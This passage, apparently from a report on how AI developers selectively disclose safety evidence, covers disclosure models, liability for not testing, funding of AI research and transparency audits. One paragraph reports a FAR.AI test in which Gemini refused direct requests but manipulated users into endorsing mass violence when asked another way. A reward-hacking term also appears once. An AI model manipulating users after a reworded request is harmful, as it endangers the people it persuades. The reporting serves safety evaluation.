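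Bertomeu and colleagues combine the two explanations by giving each firm a private cost of publishing that readers can only guess. If every firm has the same cost, their model reduces to the older one. If the cost is either zero or infinite, it reduces to Dye's, because a firm with no result to publish acts like one with an infinite cost. When costs are generally low, more uncertainty about them makes disclosure less likely. If developers cite security as a reason for silence and readers can't tell which of them have a real security problem, those without one can withhold results with less suspicion.

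Real companies publish more bad news than the simplest of these models allow. Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to managers' forecasts of company earnings, many of which contained bad news, and estimated that disclosure costs were high on average and varied widely. Smith suggests that managers may also disclose bad news because they want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear a lawsuit if they withhold it. So when a developer admits to one failure, an assessor can't conclude that it has admitted to all of them.

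### How many tests lie behind three passes

Developers usually have many results and choose which to show. In Shin's 2003 model of this choice, described in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a sender holds a set of two-valued signals, such as passes and fails, and can show any of them. According to the 2019 paper, unravelling fails in several models of this type when readers don't know how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that it has no more.

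Suppose a safe AI system passes a certain kind of test 90 per cent of the time and a hazardous one passes 50 per cent. Before seeing any results, a reader thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or hazardous. The developer publishes three passes under a policy of publishing every pass and hiding every failure.

If the developer ran only three tests, a safe system had a 0.9³ = 0.729 chance of passing them all, and a hazardous one had a 0.5³ = 0.125 chance. If the system passed all three, the probability that it is safe is 0.729 ÷ (0.729 + 0.125), or 85 per cent.

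If the developer ran five tests, it is hiding two failures. There are ten ways to arrange three passes and two failures, so a safe system produces this result with probability 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.073, and a hazardous one with probability 10 × 0.5⁵ = 0.313. The probability that the system is safe is then only 19 per cent. The published results are true, and they are the same whether or not the developer hid two failures.

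A reader who thinks that three and five tests are equally likely should average the probability of three passes over both cases for each kind of system, then compare the two averages. These are 0.401 for a safe system and 0.219 for a hazardous one, so the probability that the system is safe is 65 per cent. The three passes also lower the probability that the developer ran five tests from 50 to 31 per cent, because five tests usually produce some other number of passes.

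In the extreme case, a developer keeps testing until it has three passes and publishes only those. Any system that sometimes passes will eventually produce three passes, so they carry no information and the reader should stay at 50 per cent. A developer does something similar if it tries many private versions of a system on a public leaderboard and publishes only the best score.

The number of tests a developer ran is therefore also evidence, and the developer could disclose it without revealing what any dangerous test contained. It could also name the three tests that matter before running them. Three passes on those tests would then support the 85 per cent figure, no matter how many other tests it ran without disclosing them. Trial registration protects the US drug regulator in the same way. All these figures depend on the tests being independent. If a single weakness in the tests lets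 a hazardous system pass all of them, three passes support a figure below 85 per cent.

### Deciding not to test

The models so far have assumed that the developer gets its evidence by chance. In practice, the developer chooses what to test and can do so with the consequences of disclosure in mind. Milgrom, in *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009), asks whether sellers will do too little or too much testing and reporting when both are costly. Either can happen. Money spent on a test is wasted if the result changes what buyers think of a product but not what anyone does. Skipping a test that would reveal a fixable fault, however, may do the public great harm.

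Matthews and Postlewaite published an early model of the choice in 1985. In their model, as *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) describes it, the seller either gets a fully informative, verifiable result or learns nothing. Suppose that, on the scale from 0 to 1, a test costs 0.05 and readers, who assume that nobody tests, rate every silent developer at 0.5. A developer could test in secret, publish any result above 0.5 and withhold the rest. This would raise its expected rating to 0.625, a gain of 0.125, which exceeds the cost of the test. Readers will eventually work this out and treat silence as a failed test, so developers will have to test and publish just to avoid the bottom rating.

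Now suppose a law requires developers to publish every result they obtain, and they obey it. Readers can now infer from silence that a developer hasn't tested, so they rate it at 0.5. Testing also gives an expected rating of 0.5 but costs 0.05, so no developer tests. A rule that requires developers to publish results can therefore reduce the number of results unless it also requires them to run specific tests. The effect is weaker when developers want the results for their own reasons, such as finding faults that would annoy customers.

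Liability for harm can also discourage testing, depending on what a victim must prove in court. Suppose an AI system has a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would cause $100 million of harm. A $2 million test would find the fault, and repairing it would cost $20 million.

If the developer must pay for any harm its system causes, not testing costs it $10 million on average. Testing costs an average of $4 million, for the test and a 10 per cent chance of the repair, so the developer tests. If it must pay only for harms it knew about, not testing costs it nothing, so it never tests, and the public bears the expected $10 million. This helps explain why some companies, in Proctor's phrase, treat ignorance as a kind of insurance.

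The ostrich instruction on deliberate ignorance partly closes the gap. A broader rule would also hold the developer liable if it failed to run a test that a reasonable company would have run. Not testing would then cost $10 million again, if a court could identify those tests. Even a fully liable developer may decide not to test if it can't pay the damages. A company that would go bankrupt after paying $30 million faces an expected loss of only $3 million from not testing, which is less than the $4 million cost of testing.

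### Misleading people with true results

The readers in the economists' models understand how the sender chooses its evidence, but Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, study readers who don't. They start from the tobacco industry's habit of promoting independent research that suited it. In 1954, for example, the industry's research committee sent a pamphlet of favourable findings to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. Historians can document such efforts but can't observe what would have happened without them, so Weatherall and colleagues built a computer simulation in which they could add or remove the propagandist.

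In the simulation, scientists choose between an old treatment, which they know works half the time, and a new one, which is slightly better but, as far as they know, could be slightly worse. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence that the new treatment is better. Those who favour it try it on a fixed number of patients each round and share the results with their neighbours in a network. Everyone then updates their beliefs with Bayes' rule, which also gave the figures for the three passes.

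Policymakers collect no data, start out sceptical of the new treatment, and listen to some of the scientists. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and passes on to the policymakers only those that make the new treatment look worse. It never invents anything or interferes with the scientists. Under many settings, the scientists converged on the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

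Smaller studies give the propagandist more misleading results to choose from. Suppose the new treatment works 55 per cent of the time, and the alternative hypothesis is that it works 45 per cent of the time. Ten-patient studies average 5.5 successes, a result that multiplies the odds in favour of the true hypothesis by 1.22. A study with four successes multiplies those odds by 0.67, which exactly cancels two average studies. About 26 per cent of ten-patient studies have four successes or fewer. With a hundred patients in each study, about 13 per cent favour the false hypothesis, and with a thousand, fewer than one in a thousand do.

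Weatherall and colleagues describe the outcome as a tug of war. On average, a policymaker's belief in the truth after each round is the previous belief multiplied by *Y*ₛ, the scientists' pull, and by *Y*ₚ, the propagandist's. *Y*ₛ is always above 1 and *Y*ₚ is always below 1. If their product is below 1, a longer debate leaves policymakers further from the truth. Earlier simulations by Zollman had found that slow consensus can keep scientists from settling on a mistake too early. When the propagandist is winning, the same delay gives it more time to find and spread misleading results.

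Policymakers did better when they listened to more scientists, when the new treatment was much better than the old one, and when individual studies were large. But they often did worse when there were more scientists and they still listened to the same number. A policymaker with time to listen to only five scientists learns nothing from a sixth, but the propagandist can use the sixth scientist's flukes.

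In another version, the propagandist runs its own studies honestly but publishes only those that favour the old treatment. Its best strategy is to make the studies as small as possible. If the new treatment works 55 per cent of the time, one study of 1,000 patients would almost certainly favour it. But if the propagandist splits those patients into 1,000 studies of one patient each, it can publish about 450 failures and withhold all the successes. Weatherall and colleagues argue that passing on other people's chance results is often more effective than this, and is also cheaper and harder to detect.

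Reporting can mislead policymakers even when nobody intends it to. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist in their model with a journalist who reported one result for each side every round, much as American broadcasting rules required from 1949 to 1987. Policymakers who relied on this journalist still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two results at random, and balanced reporting never made their beliefs more accurate.

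Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation can't establish what happened in the tobacco case. Theirs also makes the propagandist's job fairly easy, because the policymakers treat the propagandist's results as an ordinary sample and may count a study twice if they also hear of it from a scientist. When they removed the double counting, the propagandist became weaker, especially against policymakers who listened to many scientists. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers could adjust for filtered evidence, but warn that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources leave a community permanently divided. The simulation is best read as an account of what happens to trusting readers. For assessors of AI systems, the problem is most worrying when tests are small, effects are slight, and many groups are publishing.

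Companies can also influence which results get produced. In *Experimentation by industrial selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) use medical history and a formal model to argue that industry money can bias a field without corrupting any researcher, as long as scientists already use different methods and the field rewards merit. A company funds the scientists whose methods tend to produce results that favor it. Those scientists then publish more, run bigger studies and train more students, who go on to use the same methods.

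Weatherall and colleagues retell Holman and Bruner's main case, which concerns a class of heart drugs. Some researchers measured whether the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats and found that they worked very well. Others later measured deaths and found that the drugs substantially increased them. Industry had funded only the first kind of study. Sound research can also serve an industry's interests. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose research convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer, because it could then point to a cause other than smoking.

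Holman and Bruner find that independent funding, a seemingly obvious remedy, makes the bias worse without further restrictions. This is plausibly because independent funders also reward merit, and the scientists with industry money already have the longest lists of publications. An AI developer could have a similar effect by paying for work from the outside evaluators whose usual methods find the fewest problems. Even if every evaluator were sincere and competent, the bias would show up only when someone compared the methods that attracted money with those that didn't, not in any single report.

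### Experiments on looking away

The theory of not testing assumes that ignorance is beneficial because of what courts or readers do. People may also prefer not to know for reasons of conscience. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested this by asking people to choose between two payments. Option A gave the chooser $6 and option B gave $5. In one version of the game, a stranger got $1 under A and $5 under B, so the chooser had to give up a dollar to be fair. In the other version, the stranger's payments were swapped, so A was better for both.

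The choosers didn't know which version they were playing, but they could find out for free by clicking a button. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, Grossman and Hua's (2025) review of the research that followed, reports that 44 per cent chose without looking. The choosers were also significantly less generous than a separate group who knew from the start that a sacrifice would help. Dana and his co-authors concluded that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to others or to themselves.

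Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the result in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment with almost the same title as the original paper. They repeated the experiment under double-blind conditions, in case people had been performing for the experimenters, and controlled for other explanations.

In *Ignorance by Choice*, Vu and colleagues (2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. They found that 40 per cent avoided information they could easily have had. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower when people could avoid the information than when they received it automatically. One would expect this fall to be smaller than the share who avoided the information, because some of them would have been selfish anyway. The British Psychological Society reports that eight of the 22 articles in the analysis were unpublished and were shared with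 the team by researchers. Including them offers some protection against selective publication, which makes many effects look larger than they are.

Results vary widely around the average. Grossman and Hua obtained figures for 14 of the published articles that used the original game, and the share of people who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 per cent. Some experiments in Norway, and some involving donations or trust, found no effect. People avoid information less when it is easy to get or when fairness costs them little, and more when they are short of time.

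How the choice is presented also matters. In one of Grossman's earlier experiments, ignorance was most common when people remained ignorant unless they acted. It fell sharply when they had to choose actively, and fell again when they would see the information unless they declined it. People easily overcame the default when ignorance no longer gave them an excuse to be selfish, which suggests that many had been using ignorance as an excuse. But Grossman and Hua also accept that inattention, poor memory and short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizeable part of the behaviour. When a participant skips the button, the experimenter can't tell whether the motive is guilt or boredom.

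### Experiments on reading silence

Unravelling requires readers to be suspicious of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) used a simple game to test whether they are. One player had private information and chose whether to disclose it, and another player then acted on what they had been told. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they believed about one another.

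The senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected the receivers to react, and on average their expectations were right. Withholding could work because many receivers weren't sceptical enough about the information they hadn't seen, unless they had repeated feedback on how their guesses had turned out.

In Dye's model, a developer withholds more when readers naively treat silence as average. Suppose the developer has a result 90 per cent of the time and naive readers rate silence at 0.5. The developer then hides every result below 0.5, whereas with careful readers it would hide only those below 0.24. It publishes 45 per cent of the time instead of 68 per cent. The true average for silent developers is about 0.30, so naive readers overrate them by about 0.20.

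### From students to companies and expert assessors

None of these percentages should be used as an estimate for AI companies. A student loses nothing by not clicking the button, but a developer that doesn't test its product may lose customers or miss a fault it would have liked to fix. Companies also have ways of not knowing that the button experiments don't capture, because each participant sits alone at a screen. For example, an engineer can learn of a problem and never report it to the executives.

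Companies also have different motives from laboratory subjects. A company has legal and commercial reasons to avoid bad news, and these may be stronger than a subject's wish to think well of themselves when a dollar is at stake. Its employees have consciences to protect, but the company itself does not. The experimental result most relevant to companies may be that ignorance can protect people from blame, which Grossman and Hua attribute to Bartling, Engl and Weber. If juries and the public also assign less blame to those who didn't know, a company gains from ignorance regardless of how its staff feel about it.

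The effect of defaults probably runs in the same direction inside companies, though its size may differ. Nobody at a company studies a possible harm until someone proposes the study, finds the money and gets permission to use the data, so ignorance is the default and no one has to choose it. Requiring a given study unless a named person signs a refusal would reverse the default and record who declined.

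Expert assessors know more than the receivers in a laboratory game, and they know that developers choose what to publish. But expertise may not be enough to correct for that selection. The doctors who read about antidepressants in journals were experts too, and the journals still made the trial results look much better than they were. A doctor could have suspected that some trials were missing without having any idea how many.

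Experts also get little of the feedback that made the laboratory receivers more sceptical. A player in a game can learn within minutes what the sender withheld, but an assessor who gives a developer the benefit of the doubt may never learn whether that was justified. Assessors could get some feedback by recording an estimate for each missing result and checking it whenever a lawsuit or a new law reveals the real figure.

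## Counts of which AI research gets done and who pays for it

Scholars look for gaps in research by sorting published papers by topic and by the authors' employers, then comparing the totals. Language models have made the sorting easier, so several large counts of AI research have appeared since 2025. They consistently show that few researchers study AI products in everyday use. Their estimates of how much safety research there is vary more, because each count uses a different definition.

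### Research on AI in everyday use

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares what AI developers and universities publish. The researchers gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They took papers from OpenAlex, an open research database, and added others from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They split credit for each paper among institutions by number of authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. They classed 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research, with help from a language model.

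They also searched every title and abstract for words connected with high-risk uses and effects of AI, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities' matched. The companies published about 8 papers on misinformation and 9 on medical settings, while the universities published 53 on each. Neither group published anything on addiction to chatbots or on the relationships people form with them.

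Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect these subjects. Universities published more than twice as many papers overall, so the figures suggest that they neglect these subjects almost as much. The companies published 24 papers on factual and coding errors, which annoy paying customers, and the universities published 28, so the companies gave that subject a larger share of their output. The results also depend on the search terms. The search counted "reward-hacking", in which a model games its training objective, as a behavioural risk, but it could have missed a paper on emotional dependence that used none of the listed words.

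*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) reports a similar keyword search of papers from leading AI conferences. Among about 18,000 papers from 2025, the search found ten on threats to mental health or thinking skills, only two on addiction to AI, and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. Researchers in other fields study these questions, and *Brainrot* reviews some of their findings, but little of this work appears at the conferences where people who build AI systems present their research.

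Safety researchers also seldom use evidence from outside the laboratory. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their titles and abstracts. They counted 2,182 as safety research, defined as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Of these, 94 per cent relied on automated scores, 0.8 per cent drew on deployed systems and 0.4 per cent on audits. Papers on AI ethics drew on deployed systems six times as often, but still in less than 5 per cent of cases. An abstract may not mention all of a paper's evidence, so the true figures could be somewhat higher.

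### Safety's share of AI research

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a count much like Silva and Oduro's at three machine-learning conferences. *The state of global AI safety research*, an older estimate from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, covers AI research of every kind.

| Count | Papers covered | How it identifies safety research | Safety's share |
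|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 at ten conferences | Language models read titles and abstracts | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 55,794 at three conferences | A language model reads titles and abstracts | 0.3% in 2019, 6.1% in 2025, 8.3% in 2026 so far |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Leading AI conferences, 2022–25 | Keywords in titles and abstracts | 9% in 2022, 12% in 2025 |
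| ETO | AI research worldwide, 2017–22 | A broad definition that includes fairness | 2% |

In all three conference counts, safety research grew faster than the conferences themselves. But the keyword search put safety research's share of 2025 papers at about twice what the language models found. The counts differ more on narrower topics. Silva and Oduro's models found 11 papers whose main subject was testing for dangerous capabilities, and the LessWrong count found 55. Only the LessWrong count covers 2026, which may explain some of the difference, but a gap this wide suggests that topic totals depend heavily on the classifier.

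Silva and Oduro tested their classifier by repeating the work on samples with a second model. The two models agreed 98 per cent of the time on whether a paper belonged in the study. They agreed 85 per cent of the time on whether safety or ethics was one of its main goals, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because most papers met that criterion. One of the researchers then labelled the cases where the models disagreed by hand, and agreed with the original model in 73 per cent of them.

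Topics also stop counting as safety research when they succeed. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. *A genealogy of AI safety*, another LessWrong post, traces the method's growth from 25 papers in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, by which time it was standard practice. A count that excluded the method once it became standard would show safety research shrinking while developers were widely adopting one of its results.

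Counts also miss research that developers do in-house and never publish, and conference counts leave out the reports and blog posts in which much safety work appears. Adding blog posts can mean comparing unlike publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), on a personal website, compares 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind, and reports that safety's share of Anthropic's output has fallen. The writer admits that a post on a company's front page is not equivalent to an entry in an index of papers. The reported fall may only mean that Anthropic has begun to write more about its products.

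### Which gaps are undone science

A topic with few papers counts as undone science only when someone can say why the research is needed. The specialists who answered *Expert Survey* (2025) gave the highest priority to evaluating, monitoring and forecasting dangerous capabilities. They also ranked multi-agent safety highly, meaning the risks that arise when AI systems interact, but only 45 of the 2,328 safety papers in the LessWrong count are about it. The survey's sample was limited, though, and its respondents were experts rather than the civil society groups that Frickel and his colleagues had in mind.

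Silva and Oduro come closer to speaking for such groups. They work at organisations concerned with AI's effects on society, and they argue that safety research neglects harm to Black people. Only 8 of the 2,182 papers they classed as safety research mention race, and none names Black communities. They acknowledge that this result is partly due to their definitions, because they class most work on social bias as ethics. So they also checked the wording of all 254 papers focused on race, in any category, and found only 3 that described racial harm in terms of safety.

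Those 254 papers show that the research exists, even if safety researchers take little part in it. Silva and Oduro also give a reason for safety researchers to get involved. Several of the papers found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, harmed minority users, especially speakers of African American English. People who build such filters need to know this, even if the finding comes from another field.

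### Who pays

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Abdalla and Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They looked up 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 per cent) had received a grant or award from a large technology company at some point. Among those who had published on the ethics of AI, the figure was 19 of 33 (58 per cent). When they also counted funding for graduate study and past jobs, the figure rose to 32 of 33.

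The Abdallas said they couldn't prove that the companies meant to influence anyone. Their data also give little sign that companies singled out ethics researchers, because the share was the same, 58 per cent, among all professors who worked on AI.

Gnewuch and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed the funding acknowledgments in 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. The share that credited industry rose from under 2 per cent in 2015 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022, the last year of data. Public bodies and non-profits funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. These figures are compatible with the Abdallas', because the Abdallas count a professor as funded after a single award from Google years ago, even if none of the professor's papers acknowledge Google.

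Acknowledgments also give little information about research by companies' own staff. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued that industry was taking the lead in basic AI research, according to MIT Sloan. They found that 38 per cent of papers at leading conferences in 2020 had at least one author from industry, more than three times the share that acknowledged industry funding.

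These counts don't show that the money changed what anyone studied. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that industry ties are widespread, that researchers often fail to disclose them, and that work with such ties leans towards certain topics. The researchers checked every tie by hand but couldn't tell whether companies had changed scientists' priorities or had chosen scientists who already shared the companies' priorities. In Holman and Bruner's model of industry funding, companies could bias a whole field just by choosing which scientists to fund.

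Charitable funding is concentrated too. In the LessWrong count, 120 safety papers credit the foundation Open Philanthropy, while the next most common charitable funder has 10. But most safety papers no longer come from the specialist organisations and funders tracked in the count. These contributed to 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 and 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that could be checked.

Outside evaluators have much less money than the developers they examine, though some have grown quickly. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. By comparison, Ahmed's team noted that Google's parent company spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019. The computing power behind leading models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's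 *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

The ratio doesn't show whether evaluators have enough money, because testing a model costs far less than building one. In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR said that each of its three main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. Its plans have grown since, and the new commitments may cover several years, but money may no longer be its main constraint. Donations fund METR, but it still depends on developers for access to their models, which donors can't provide. Developers also let METR use the models for free.

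Small grants can matter as well. Founders Pledge, a charity that recommends where to donate, describes a test by the research group FAR.AI in which Google's model Gemini refused direct requests to persuade people to support mass violence, but would manipulate users into endorsing it when asked another way. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance rate on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge uses this example to explain a $500,000 grant, so it has a reason to choose a success.

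### Why the work stays undone

Lack of computing power is the most obvious obstacle. Nur Ahmed told the Financial Times, in an article reposted by beSpacific, that many researchers had abandoned lines of work because they lacked the computing power or engineers to compete with industry. Many now study smaller models instead. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology and found that the typical open model they used had 8 billion weights. Universities can run models of that size, but results from them may not hold for frontier AI systems.

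Developers also hire many of the people who might otherwise study them. Ahmed's team found that almost 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America went to industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Companies had also increased their hiring of AI professors eightfold since 2006. Employers have a say in what these researchers study and publish, though some of the researchers do safety work that no university could support.

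Other studies are impossible without usage data. Developers hold the logs of what people ask and how the models answer, along with safety incident reports and internal test results. Strauss and colleagues say outsiders have to rely on incidents that reach the press and limited collections of chats, which they attribute to competition and the fear of lawsuits. Privacy is another good reason to keep logs closed, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. Strauss and colleagues propose that verified academics see limited samples, accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators be able to demand whatever they need. Privacy techniques would protect the people in the logs.

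Even researchers who need only an ordinary account may be breaking the rules, because testing whether a model will help with a crime requires asking it to, and developers' terms of service often forbid that. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that these terms and their enforcement discourage honest safety testing. The terms exist to prevent misuse, and a company can't easily tell a researcher's attack from a criminal's. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the same study of seven developers, adds that companies sometimes suspend researchers who report flaws.

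In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk about the proposal, Longpre said that researchers without connections to the leading developers feared losing their accounts, and perhaps the chance of a job there. Some developers run programmes that give chosen researchers permission to test, but this lets the company decide who may look for its faults. The evidence for this chilling effect comes mostly from conversations with researchers, and nobody has counted the studies that people dropped because of it.

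Longpre and his colleagues wanted developers to promise not to punish good-faith research, a promise known as a *safe harbour*. The Federation of American Scientists also published a proposal that Congress protect such research. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with people who find security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI testing. It protects researchers only where an organisation adopts it.

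That same month, Brundage and colleagues were still calling for safe harbours, which suggests the idea was far from widely adopted. Their version would protect researchers from lawsuits and account bans if they reported flaws responsibly and left sensitive data alone. If anyone disputed this, researchers would have to show afterwards that they had met the conditions. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers could write these promises into their own contracts now, without waiting for a law.

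Finally, developers switch off old models, partly because each one costs money to keep running, and nobody can then repeat experiments on them. Dong and colleagues' collection includes 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Of these, 72 per cent had used at least one such model that its developer had since marked for retirement, and 34 per cent had used at least one that had already been switched off. Most of the papers in this second group also used models that were still running, but in 1,348 papers, about 7 per cent of the total, every closed model from these developers had been switched off. Only 14 per cent of mentions of closed models gave the exact version.

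Medical research has the same problem. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched 61,077 abstracts and analysed 8,931 mentions of specific models. In 42 per cent of those mentions, the model had already been retired when the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years. A third of the papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after Anthropic had retired it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study of 15 models, 10 of which were unavailable about two months after the measurements.

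When a model is no longer available, researchers can still test whether a finding about it holds for newer models. But if a newer model behaves differently, they can't tell whether the original result was wrong or the models differ. Researchers can avoid this problem by using models whose weights they can keep, but they then study fewer of the systems that most people use. Many don't check one another's results anyway. In a pilot described in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), researchers found no independent verification in any of the papers they coded.

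### What developers publish and what has become cheap

Developers produce some of the most influential safety research. Strauss and colleagues found that 16 per cent of the companies' papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12 per cent of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the six universities did.

The field looks less dependent on these companies when measured by papers than by citations. In the LessWrong count, Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 safety papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. Together these make up at most about a tenth of the total, since some papers may have authors from more than one of the companies. Most safety papers come from elsewhere, but they often build on methods and questions that developers introduced. If developers stopped publishing, the number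 of papers would fall only slightly, but the loss to the field could be severe.

Some of the obstacles are also shrinking. A few years ago, sorting 69,290 papers by hand would have taken a team of assistants many months. A small-grants programme supported the LessWrong count, whose makers released all the code and data so that others could repeat it. Dong and colleagues note that AI agents now automate literature reviews, programming and entire AI research projects. A group studying whether a chatbot handles caste disputes worse than racial ones could have agents write and run thousands of test conversations, though people who understand caste would still need to judge the answers.

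Agents don't help with research that needs a developer's cooperation, because they can't supply usage logs, permission to test, or a model that its developer has switched off. As other research gets cheaper, more of the remaining gaps will probably be ones that only developers can close.

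## Audits of what developers disclose

Researchers can find some of the gaps that only developers can close by checking what developers publish. They list what a good disclosure would contain, then mark each item as present or absent in a company's public documents. They don't need access to internal files, and they can apply the same list to every company.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

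The best-known audit of this kind covers companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators based on recent research and the lessons of earlier editions. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks; and 36 cover what happens after release. Each indicator has a definition and an example of an adequate disclosure, and a company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies.

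The researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, they compiled reports from public sources. Two people independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The companies could then respond with corrections or new disclosures, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The final average was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

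Companies disclosed least about the size and make-up of their training data, where they earned 15 per cent of the available points, compared with 25 per cent for data on how people use their models and 26 per cent for computing power. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. None adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model was trained on the answers.

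| Edition | Companies scored | Source of information | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Companies' own reports | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies' own reports, six compiled by the researchers | 41 | 95 |

The editions aren't directly comparable, which makes the apparent sharp decline since 2024 hard to interpret. Only nine indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, the researchers made several others stricter, and the set of companies changed. Individual cases are better evidence that some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

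IBM's score shows that a company can answer almost every question on the list. It is much less informative about frontier risk, because IBM put the total cost of building its model at about $10 million. A company with a far more expensive model has more to lose by describing how it was made, and its answers about risk matter more. The index gives one point for disclosing water use and one for disclosing a risk evaluation, so a company can score well without publishing much that an assessor of catastrophic risk would need.

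### What a blank can mean

When an audit finds no information on an item, the information may never have existed, the developer may be withholding it for good or bad reasons, or it may be public and the researchers missed it. Wan and colleagues also had an AI agent search for disclosures by the six companies that didn't submit reports. On average, the agent found information that the human team had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that the team had found on 8.

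The index partly addresses cases where a developer lacks the information requested. A company that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used, so it can now earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does know. In 2024 several companies explained gaps in their disclosures about the people who produce training data by stating that they employed no such people. These statements don't solve the problem Dye identified, that silence can hide a bad result, because outsiders have to take the company's word for them.

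Common sense can sometimes settle whether undisclosed information exists. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its main model, yet companies that charge by usage must keep such figures. Those companies are withholding evidence, though a list of what they left out can't show why. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that fear of liability discourages them from reporting risks. Secrecy for these reasons protects the company, whereas secrecy about security may also protect the public.

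Eight of the 13 companies described how they guard their models against theft in enough detail to earn the point, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for not disclosing information on other indicators. This suggests that companies can safely say something about security, but an audit of public documents can't test whether they could also safely disclose the items they left out.

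### Scoring the safety frameworks

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train or release, and what to do if it is. Twelve companies published one after the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They rated each framework against each criterion on a scale from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment, and gave firm wording such as "we will" a higher score than "we may consider".

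Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, OpenAI scored 33 per cent, and Cohere scored lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would have scored 51 per cent, so the difficulty of the subject can't explain many of the low scores.

All twelve frameworks scored below 25 per cent on defining a *risk tolerance*, the most risk a company is willing to accept. A company could state this as a number of deaths, an amount of economic damage, or a scenario it would not accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, so readers can't check whether a company's safeguards meet its own standard. The frameworks also scored close to zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet.

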